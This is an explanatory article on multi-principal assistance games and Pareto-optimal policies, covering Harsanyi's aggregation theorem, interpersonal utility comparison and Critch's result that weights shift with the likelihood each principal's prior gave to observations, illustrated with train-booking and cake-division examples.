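# Multi-principal assistance games and Pareto-optimal policies for principals who disagree

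## One AI agent serving several people: the problem and its terms

A multi-principal assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI agent that acts for several people at once and does not know at the start what each of them wants. In economics, a principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the model in 2020. It applies an old question from economics and philosophy, how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to a machine that acts and learns over time. Much of the theory concerns Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is the rule the agent follows, and it is Pareto-optimal when no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The subject gets difficult when the principals disagree about the facts as well as about what they want.

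Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, ask their shared AI assistant to book their train to a trade fair. They can travel the evening before and pay for a hotel, or catch the first train on the day of the fair. Ana is giving the opening talk and cares most about arriving on time. Ben manages the budget and would rather not pay for a hotel. Ana also thinks a rail strike that day is more likely than not, while Ben thinks it's unlikely. The assistant can make only one booking for both of them.

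Assistants already face requests like this. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 50 group chats from an application with a working assistant for groups. In one chat, nine people planned to leave on 1 May until one member proposed 30 April, which would avoid the holiday rush but cost about 50 yuan more each. The group agreed, and the assistant had to write a single reminder about tickets and costs that was right for all nine. Yet Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most language models are trained on the assumption of one user and one objective.

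### The game with one human

The multi-principal model grew out of a game with a single human. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game, which later papers mostly call the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. The starting state of the world and the value of θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how probable each value was beforehand. At every step, both players see the current state and choose an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state.

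Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot the same payoff as the human but left it uncertain what that payoff was. The robot's fixed aim is for the human to get what she wants, and it improves as it learns what that is. If it instead took over the preferences of a woman it watched making coffee every morning, it would end up wanting coffee for itself. Because the robot and the human share a payoff, they have no conflict of interest, and the human has good reason to teach the robot what she wants.

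Their example with office supplies shows how strong that reason can be. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. Suppose it expects two staples from a human whose θ is below one third. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and one third, takes the average, one sixth, and makes 90 staples.

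A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If only her own two items counted, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples may lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When she and the robot use the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that knows the game interprets this choice correctly, but an observer who assumed it simply showed her taste would not.

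Researchers have since extended the one-human game well beyond the paperclip example. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Paired with a simulated human, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version in which two players whose interests don't conflict play repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. Over time, their algorithms earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share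 unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

### What a second human changes

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, put several humans in the place of one. Each has a private reward function, R₁, R₂ and so on, which the robot cannot see. The robot pursues a combination of them:

R* = W(R₁, …, R_N)

N is the number of humans and W is a social welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. Each human pursues only their own reward. People can also differ in patience. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an agent whose principals discount the future at different rates, and adds up their discounted payoffs.

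When an agent serves more than one human, there may be no policy that fully suits everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper with the same main title, gives a small example. Two humans face three actions. One values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither human ranks it first. A robot that learned only each person's first choice would have no way to find it.

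The humans may also gain by misleading the robot. In the office-supplies example, the robot might serve one human with θ = 0.4 and another with θ = 0.7, and maximise the sum of their rewards. If it knows both values, it makes 50 of each item, worth 50 to each human. But if the first human acts as though her θ were 0.1 and the robot believes her, it makes 90 staples. She then gets 54 and the other human gets 27, so the total drops from 100 to 81. If the robot served only her, she would have no reason to pretend, because it would make 90 staples anyway. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their game to groups with competing objectives. They expected the extension to resemble mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people behave well.

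### Utilities, priors and likelihoods

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to show how good each one is for one principal. U₁ is Ana's here and U₂ is Ben's:

| Outcome | Ana (U₁) | Ben (U₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Evening train | 8 | 3 |
| Morning train, no strike | 10 | 10 |
| Morning train, strike | 0 | 4 |

Both would rather sleep at home if the trains run. In a strike, Ana loses everything she came for, whereas Ben would slightly rather miss the opening than pay for the hotel. We can use the numbers to compare gambles for one person, but we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an 8 means as much for Ana as it does for Ben.

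A prior is the set of probabilities that a principal holds when the agent's policy is chosen, before the agent has observed anything. Ana's prior puts the chance of a strike at 60%, and Ben's puts it at 20%. Suppose they agree that if a strike is coming, the union will post a notice a week ahead with probability 90%, and that if none is coming, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm.

The assistant looks and finds a notice. Ana's prior gave this a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Ben's gave it 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. These figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability that each principal's prior gave to what the agent then observed. Statisticians more often speak of the likelihood of a single hypothesis, but here the term applies to a person's whole prior. Ana's prior made the notice more than twice as probable as Ben's did, and on one view of the problem she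 should therefore get more say.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a strike by dividing the probability of a strike together with a notice by the probability of a notice. This is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%, for Ana and 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, for Ben. Both probabilities have moved in the same direction, but Ana and Ben still disagree.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assume that the principals know each other's priors, have already taken the disagreement into account, and do not wish to revise any further. They call this assumption critical. It sets aside the objection that Ben should have changed his beliefs earlier, on hearing that a sensible colleague was so worried. The assumption fits a dispute that has continued after discussion better than one between two people who have not yet talked.

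### Policies and Pareto-optimality

A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. One policy is "book the evening train", and another is "wait a week, then book the evening train if there is a notice and the morning train if there is none".

The standard setting for such rules is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation that depends on the state, it acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The one-human assistance game reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ to act optimally.

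For several principals, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and then Critch and Russell wrote down each person's outlook as a separate POMDP. All of these share the same actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, so that one policy can run in every one of them. The probabilities and utilities may differ. For principal j, the probability of a whole course of events under policy π is

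Pⱼ(s, o, a; π) = Pⱼ(s₁) × ∏ᵢ Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) π(aᵢ | hᵢ) Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

where s, o and a stand for the states, observations and actions, and hᵢ is the history up to step i. Every factor carries the index j except π. The principals share the agent's behaviour and may share nothing else. Weighting Uⱼ by these probabilities gives Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π], the utility that principal j expects from the policy. Critch and Russell let Uⱼ depend on the whole sequence of states, so it need not be a running total of rewards.

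If waiting for the notice costs nothing, Ana and Ben can expect the following:

| Policy | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Evening train in any case | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Morning train in any case | 4.00 | 8.80 |
| Wait; evening train only if there is a notice | 8.24 | 8.06 |

Ana's expected utility is 8.24 because she assigns a probability of 58% to a notice, which leads to the evening train (worth 8), 36% to no notice and no strike (worth 10), and 6% to a strike without notice (worth 0). The same calculation with Ben's probabilities and utilities gives 8.06.

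For Critch and Russell, a policy is Pareto-optimal if every other policy that raises one principal's expected utility lowers someone else's. Choosing the evening train in any case fails this test, because waiting is better for both principals. Waiting passes, because any other policy would lower Ana's expected utility. Critch's own paper uses a slightly looser definition, under which a policy fails only if some other policy is better for both principals. The two definitions differ only when another policy is better for one principal and equally good for the other.

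All the figures in the table are ex ante, which Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe as "evaluated before the agent has taken any actions". Each principal judges the policy by their own prior, before the agent's observations come in. An ex post judgement is made after those observations and can differ. Once the notice is up, the waiting policy sends both colleagues on the evening train, which is worth 3 to Ben. He now puts the probability of a strike at 69%, but he still expects the morning train to be worth about 5.8 to him. He would therefore like to get out of the policy, even though accepting it was not a mistake. The booking is not wasteful even ex post, because switching to the morning train would cut Ana's expected value from 8 to about 0.7.

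Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement, because it rules out waste but does not determine how to share. "Morning train in any case", which Ben would choose if the assistant were his alone, is Pareto-optimal even though it leaves Ana with less than half of what she could have had. In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Always giving Bob the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, since Alice can get some only if Bob gets less. In general, whatever policy is best for one person is Pareto-optimal, provided that it settles ties in favour of the others.

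The assistant that serves Ana and Ben therefore has three separate problems. First, it needs a way to weigh their interests against each other, such as the fixed weights that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports. Second, even if Ana and Ben agree to count equally, it must decide how to handle their disagreement about the chance of a strike, which one of them puts at 60% and the other at 20%. It could use each person's own figure, settle on a common one, or give more weight to whoever turns out to have predicted better. Third, even if they agree on that too, it must learn what they want and believe, and Ana, who knows the rule by now, may benefit from saying 90% instead of her real estimate.

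## First view: maximise a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utility

The fixed-weight rule tells an agent to multiply each principal's expected utility by a weight that never changes, add up the results and choose the policy with the highest total. Harsanyi's theorem gives the rule its main support. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued from three premises. Every individual ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group, or whoever chooses on its behalf. Everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, the group respects unanimity: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it better, the group finds it better too. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

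U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + a_N U_N + constant

Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* why the exact form of the unanimity premise matters. Harsanyi's original version required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. This yields a weighted sum, but some weights could be negative, in which case the group would count a person's gain as a loss. The stronger version above makes every weight positive.

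Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses little more than a coin toss. Suppose the assistant has to book one hotel room for Ana and one for Ben, and each room is good, middling or poor. For each of them, a good room is worth 1 and a poor one 0. A middling room is worth 0.7 to Ana, so she is indifferent between having it and having a 70% chance of a good room and a 30% chance of a poor one. It is worth 0.4 to Ben. On the group's scale, two good rooms are worth 1 and two poor rooms 0. A good room for Ana with a poor one for Ben is worth w, and the reverse is worth v. The unknown is x, the group's value for two middling rooms.

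Suppose a fair coin can decide the rooms in one of two ways. In the first, heads gives both colleagues middling rooms and tails gives both poor ones. In the second, heads gives Ana a middling room and Ben a poor one, and tails does the opposite. Each colleague has an even chance of a middling room either way, so both are indifferent between the two, and the group must be too.

The first toss is worth half of x. The value of the second depends on what a middling room for Ana is worth to the group when Ben has a poor one. Ana regards her room as equal to a 70% chance of a good one, and nothing changes for Ben, so the group must agree with her. That makes it worth 0.7w. By the same reasoning, a middling room for Ben alone is worth 0.4v. Therefore

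½x = ½(0.7w) + ½(0.4v), so x = 0.7w + 0.4v

The addition comes from the ordinary rules of probability. The proof allows w and v to be any two positive numbers that add up to 1. It also assumes that the assistant can give Ana any room, regardless of what Ben gets, which isn't true of a shared train booking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem still holds without this assumption, but the algebra gets harder and the weights may no longer be unique.

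### The geometric version

The same kind of sum appears when we look only at what the agent can achieve. We can plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. In the train example, taking the morning train regardless is the point (4.00, 8.80), and waiting for the union's notice is (8.24, 8.06). Critch and Russell assume that the agent can also choose between policies at random before it starts. Choosing between these two with a fair coin gives (6.12, 8.43), the midpoint of the line between them, and a biased coin can give any other point on that line. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points.

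For any pair of weights, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Raising the total moves this line up and to the right, and the last points it touches in the set are the best the agent can do with those weights. Because the set is convex, every point on its upper-right boundary is one of these last points for some choice of weights, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, since making one principal better off without making the other worse off would raise the total.

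For Ana and Ben, waiting gives the higher weighted sum when Ana has more than about 15% of the total weight, and the morning train does when she has less. At the threshold, both policies and every coin toss between them give the same sum.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Utility numbers have no common unit, so the sum can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The three-option example from Fickinger and colleagues shows how. The compromise, B here, has the highest total, but if we multiply the first person's numbers by three, that person's favourite wins instead:

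| Option | First person | Second person | Sum | First person, tripled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first person's preferences are the same on both scales. B is worth two thirds as much as A, so they would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were above two thirds. An agent therefore can't learn which column to use by watching this person choose among gambles. The compromise has the highest weighted sum only when the multiplier is between one half and two.

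Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time and are often right. In his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. He argued that people enjoy different things because of their genes, education and experience, but that the same psychological laws link these causes to enjoyment in everyone. A comparison is therefore an estimate of something real, even if it is often wrong. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure other people take in very esoteric abstract art.

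Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them by suggesting a possible unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that if these increases count equally for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income. Harsanyi's argument gives a reason to think comparisons can be true or false, but a machine that learns only from choices would need other evidence to make them.

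### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the obvious starting point. Harsanyi supported them with a thought experiment in which an observer chooses for a group and has an equal chance of being any of its members. An observer who maximises expected utility would then maximise the average of everyone's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach a similar result from the impartiality principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But both arguments require a way to compare different people's utility or well-being, and without one, "count Ana and Ben equally" doesn't specify what to maximise.

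One way to supply a unit is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. In the three-option example, B then scores two thirds for each person and wins with a total of 1.33 against 1.00, even if the first person's original numbers are tripled. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of this rule from axioms. One sets the scale using only the options on the current menu, while the other uses every option conceivable in the setting, available or not.

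The choice between them can decide whether someone lives or dies. Peitler and Schlag discuss a case in which four children can have 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but only if a fifth child goes without the cure for a fatal illness. If the scale covers only these two options, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the extra toys win by four to one. If the scale also covers conceivable outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy barely changes a child's score, and the cure wins.

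With two options, then, rescaling within the menu is the same as a majority vote. With more options, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the table had a fourth option, worth −5.4 to the first person and 0 to the second. The first person's scores for A, B and C would become 1, 0.97 and 0.9, the totals would become 1.00, 1.63 and 1.90, and C would win. The wider scale avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as conceivable.

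Nash bargaining avoids the problem of units in another way. It maximises the product of people's gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. Tripling one person's utilities triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. If both people in the example would get 0 without a deal, Nash bargaining selects B, with a product of 0.16, because A and C each leave someone with no gain and so have a product of 0.

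But the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose the first person could get 0.3 alone and the second still nothing. The highest product now comes from a lottery with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B, which gives them 0.45 and 0.30. A fixed-weight rule would accept that lottery only if it counted the first person's utility twice as heavily as the second's. The better fallback has therefore given the first person extra weight. That may be reasonable between companies that could each build their own system, but it's harder to defend when one person's fallback is poor through no fault of their own. The implied weights also change from one problem to the next. Peitler and Schlag point out that no single group preference that satisfies the expected-utility axioms can produce Nash's solutions, so anyone who adopts those solutions gives up one of Harsanyi's premises.

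Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that these methods have more in common than their history suggests. They define a unit of utility as a standard change in circumstances that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, and apply the idea to gambles over sums of money. If the change moves a fixed amount of probability from the smallest prize to the largest, adding up utilities amounts to the 0–1 rule. Moving probability between other prizes gives other sets of fixed weights. If the change instead multiplies the chance of getting more than the smallest prize by a fixed factor, utilities become logarithms, and adding them ranks options as Nash's product does. In a sufficiently diverse group, people's preferences rule out all units except these and their combinations, but don't determine which of those to use.

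Designers of real systems face the same choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that represents each stakeholder's values as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome. The method scales each list to Euclidean length 1 and averages the lists. An alternative, also mentioned in the paper, is to make each list add up to 1. Suppose that one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features, and another cares about both equally. The average then weights the first feature about 2.4 times as heavily as the second under the first scaling, and three times as heavily under the alternative.

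Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't keep the weights fixed when people's utility functions change. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) explain in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* that it applies to one set of utility functions at a time, and a different set could come with different weights. Later versions add premises that keep the weights constant. A long-running assistant would need similar premises, or Ana's influence could change whenever her tastes did.

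### The case for a sum and the objection from distribution

The best argument for the fixed-weight rule is that an agent that breaks the unanimity premise will sometimes choose what everyone considers worse. And because every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, principals who refuse to discuss weights will still get a policy that implies them, so it seems better to set them openly. Weights also let the agent take into account how strongly people feel. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recalls the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow's result depends on excluding comparisons between people, which Harsanyi's theorem includes through the weights. Harsanyi's theorem also tolerates small violations of unanimity, which still lead to something close to a weighted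 sum, according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025).

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the theorem had much to do with welfare. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, so a cautious person and a bold one may have different utilities but the same welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) offers a partial answer. It imagines an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, and assumes that this ranking can be extended to gambles in line with Harsanyi's premises. The welfare numbers must then also work as expected-utility numbers, and anyone else who accepts the premises must maximise a weighted sum of them. The weights need not be equal, and a critic who thinks that welfare is separate from attitudes to risk can reject the assumption that the ranking extends to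 gambles in this way.

Even if the numbers measure welfare, a sum ignores how welfare is distributed. Suppose one policy gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, and another gives them 5 each. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher sum, 11 to 10. Before opting for the sum, Fickinger and colleagues mention an egalitarian rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person. That rule would choose the second policy. A weighted sum could choose it too, with weights of 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben, so the dispute is about whether the weights may depend on who is doing badly.

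The philosopher John Rawls made a similar rule, maximin, central to his theory of justice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, it would keep Ana and Ben at 5 each rather than give Ana 100 and Ben 4.9. Maximin also requires comparisons between people. Harsanyi later explained that we have to compare their levels of utility to use maximin, and their gains and losses to use a sum. If we add 1 to all the first person's numbers in the three-option example, the sum still favours B, but maximin switches from B to C.

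The utilities may already include part of the egalitarian concern. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility function equal to the square root of well-being, which makes a person prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Summed across two people, the same function gives a total of about 4.5 if each has 5 units, but only 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has nothing. On Harsanyi's premises, caution about one's own prospects goes together with priority for the worse off.

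An egalitarian who wants more than this has to reject the comparison between the two coin tosses. In the first toss Ana and Ben always get the same kind of room, while in the second one of them always does worse, which may seem a good reason to prefer the first. Some philosophers agree, and apply the unanimity premise only to outcomes that are certain, not to gambles. But if we make the second toss slightly better for both Ana and Ben, an agent with a firm preference for equality would still choose the first, against the wishes of everyone it serves. That is a serious drawback for an assistant whose principals have to agree on a policy in advance.

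### The premise of shared probabilities

Ana and Ben disagree on the odds of a strike, though they can agree on the odds of a fair coin. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, stress that Harsanyi's framework assumes known, objective probabilities. Such probabilities may not exist for a war or a financial crisis decades from now, and reasonable people may hold different beliefs about such events.

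The geometric argument still works in that case, since it uses each principal's expected utility under their own prior. But the policy chosen at the start no longer reduces to a simple rule that the agent can follow along the way. If Ana and Ben shared a prior, the agent could adopt w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ as its own utility function, update the shared prior as evidence came in, and keep the same weights throughout. Critch and Russell obtain Harsanyi's rule as this special case. When principals have different priors, as Ana and Ben do, Critch and Russell let the weights change with the evidence. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, who proved that Harsanyi's premises generally conflict when beliefs differ, instead questioned whether every unanimous preference deserves respect.

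## Second view: give more weight to those whose predictions come true

The shifting-weight rule gives each principal a starting weight, as Harsanyi's rule does. It then multiplies each weight by the likelihood that the principal's prior gave to the agent's observations, so people who predicted the observations well gain influence and the others lose it. Critch proved in 2017 that an agent's policy must follow this rule to be Pareto-optimal for principals with different priors. Critch and Russell published a second version of the theorem later that year, and Desai and colleagues published a third in 2018. The weights shift because people who disagree about the facts are often willing to bet, and a policy isn't Pareto-optimal if it leaves out a bet that everyone would accept. None of the three papers argues that good forecasters deserve more.

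### A bet on the colour of a cake

The robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who have the same utilities as before (30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none). The cake will be either red or green. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before it decides who gets what.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting. Tossing a fair coin for the cake would be worth only 15 to each. Using the colour is worth much more to them than tossing a coin because each is 90% sure of winning.

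Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on trivia. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may bet $100 on it, even if neither will ever need to know. The person holding the stakes must then use the birth year to decide who gets the money. In the same way, the robot's decision depends on the colour of the cake, although neither of the people it serves cares about the colour.

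A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this policy. Suppose that it gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. A whole cake for Alice scores 30r, a whole cake for Bob scores 30(1 − r), and an even split scores 20r + 20(1 − r), which is always 20. The colour doesn't enter into any of these scores, so the result depends only on r:

| Alice's fixed weight, r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
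|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or splits it | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

The robot could use the cake's colour to break the two ties. With r at exactly 1/3, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Bob would then expect 29, but Alice would expect only 18. However the robot breaks this tie, Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she can't expect more than 20. The same limit applies to Bob at 2/3. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them expecting less than the 27 that the bet offers, and any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 leaves both expecting less.

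Weights still work if the robot applies them to whole policies before it sees the cake. With equal weights, the bet totals 27 + 27 = 54 and splitting the cake totals 40. The theorem turns this choice between whole policies into a rule the robot can follow step by step.

### How the proof works

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the theorem "pretty easy" and just linear algebra. He guessed that nobody had proved it earlier because few people study both sequences of decisions and disagreements in belief. The proof reduces the problem of serving two principals to a single-payoff problem, which researchers already know how to solve.

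It starts from the two POMDPs that describe what Alice and Bob believe and want. By the geometric argument in the previous section, a Pareto-optimal policy π maximises

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. E₁ uses Alice's probabilities and E₂ uses Bob's.

This weighted sum has the form of an expected value, so we can merge Alice's and Bob's problems into one by imagining a biased coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the agent receives her utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the agent receives his. The agent never sees how the coin landed. Its expected utility in this combined problem is the weighted sum above, so a policy that is best for the combined problem also maximises the sum.

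In a problem with a single payoff, the best policy has a simple property, which the mathematician Richard Bellman described in the 1950s. After any history, the agent should choose whatever has the highest expected payoff from then on, without regard to what it would have done after some other history. To work out that payoff in the combined problem, the agent has to estimate how the coin landed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads after a history hᵢ:

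P(heads | hᵢ) = w₁L₁(hᵢ) / (w₁L₁(hᵢ) + w₂L₂(hᵢ))

Here Lⱼ(hᵢ) is the likelihood of the observations so far under principal j's beliefs, taking the agent's past actions as given. The actions aren't evidence about the coin, because the agent would have chosen them either way.

The expected payoff of an action a is the probability of heads times what Alice would expect from it, plus the probability of tails times what Bob would expect. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every action, so we can drop it without changing which action is best. The agent should therefore choose the action, or the lottery over actions, that maximises

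w₁L₁(hᵢ)E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, a] + w₂L₂(hᵢ)E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, a]

Under the theorem, the agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge how good an action is for Alice and Bob's beliefs to judge how good it is for Bob, after updating both on what it has seen. It then weights each person's result by their starting weight multiplied by the likelihood their beliefs gave to those observations. The value of a current action depends on what the agent will do later, so anyone computing the policy has to start at the last step and work backwards. The theorem also holds for more than two principals.

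In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If the cake is green, the figures are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake.

The theorem also explains the 15% threshold in the train example. Suppose Ana starts with 20% of the weight. Before anyone knows whether the union will post a notice, waiting to see has a weighted sum of 8.10, compared with 7.84 for taking the morning train regardless, so the assistant waits. Once a notice appears, the evening train is worth 7.31 more than the morning train to Ana under her updated beliefs, and 2.85 less to Ben under his.

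With Ana's weight still at 20%, the assistant would compare 0.2 × 7.31, about 1.5, with 0.8 × 2.85, about 2.3, and book the morning train, so it would have gained nothing by waiting. The shifting-weight rule multiplies Ana's 0.2 by 0.58 and Ben's 0.8 by 0.26, which raises her share to 36%, enough for the assistant to book the evening train as planned. Always taking the morning train, as the fixed-weight assistant does, is also Pareto-optimal, but at the starting weights it is worse than the plan to wait.

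When principals have the same prior, L₁ and L₂ are equal after every history and both expectations use the same probabilities. The common factor drops out, and the agent maximises

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | hᵢ, a]

which is Harsanyi's rule with fixed weights. The weights also stay put when people disagree only about things on which the agent gets no evidence, although it would still use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them. Being right about the world doesn't help a principal unless it also means being better at predicting what the agent observes.

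One version of the theorem has a small gap. Critch and Russell allow a weight of zero while using the stricter of the two definitions of Pareto-optimality. Suppose that Bob is full after half a cake and Alice has a weight of zero. Giving Bob the whole cake maximises the weighted sum, but it isn't strictly Pareto-optimal, because Alice could have had half without making him worse off. The rule guarantees strict Pareto-optimality only if every starting weight is above zero. Alternatively, we can use the looser definition, as Desai and colleagues do. In the original example, requiring positive weights doesn't exclude any Pareto-optimal policies. Even always giving Bob the cake is optimal when Alice's weight is positive but below 1/19.

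Critch also considers taking the imaginary coin literally. The agent would then act as if one principal's utility function were correct and it could find out whose by observing the world. Philosophers often consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" this way. Critch calls the reading a bit unnatural, but suggests it might explain why many people feel that experience can answer moral questions. If someone's mind worked roughly like a Pareto-optimal policy for several outlooks, shifting weight from one outlook to another might feel like finding out what is right.

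### How much disagreement leads to a bet

Alice and Bob can disagree about the cake's color without changing what the robot does. Suppose they start with equal weights, Alice gives red a probability of p, and Bob gives green the same probability. If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight becomes p and Bob's becomes 1 − p. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 30p, and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake only if p is above 2/3. If p is 60%, they still share it.

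We get the same threshold by asking what Alice and Bob would accept. The bet is worth 30p to each of them and an even split is worth 20, so they want to bet only if they are more than 2/3 sure.

The threshold depends on how much they dislike the risk of getting nothing. If half a cake were worth 25 to them rather than 20, each would have to be more than 83% sure. If it were worth 15, half as much as a whole cake, any disagreement would be enough.

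The best policy also depends on how finely the robot can divide the cake. Suppose it could cut the cake anywhere, and a share x was worth 50x − 20x², which gives the same values as before for none, half and all. At p = 60%, the robot would give Alice 65% of a red cake and 35% of a green one. Both people would expect about 20.45, slightly more than from an even split. When utility functions are smooth and the agent can make small adjustments, even a slight disagreement leads to a small bet. Critch explains that a policy isn't Pareto-optimal if it could include another bet that both sides would welcome.

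The principals need not be equally confident in their opposing predictions. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Starting from equal weights, Alice would end up with 82% of the total weight if the Horsemen appeared, and Bob would end up with 89% if they didn't.

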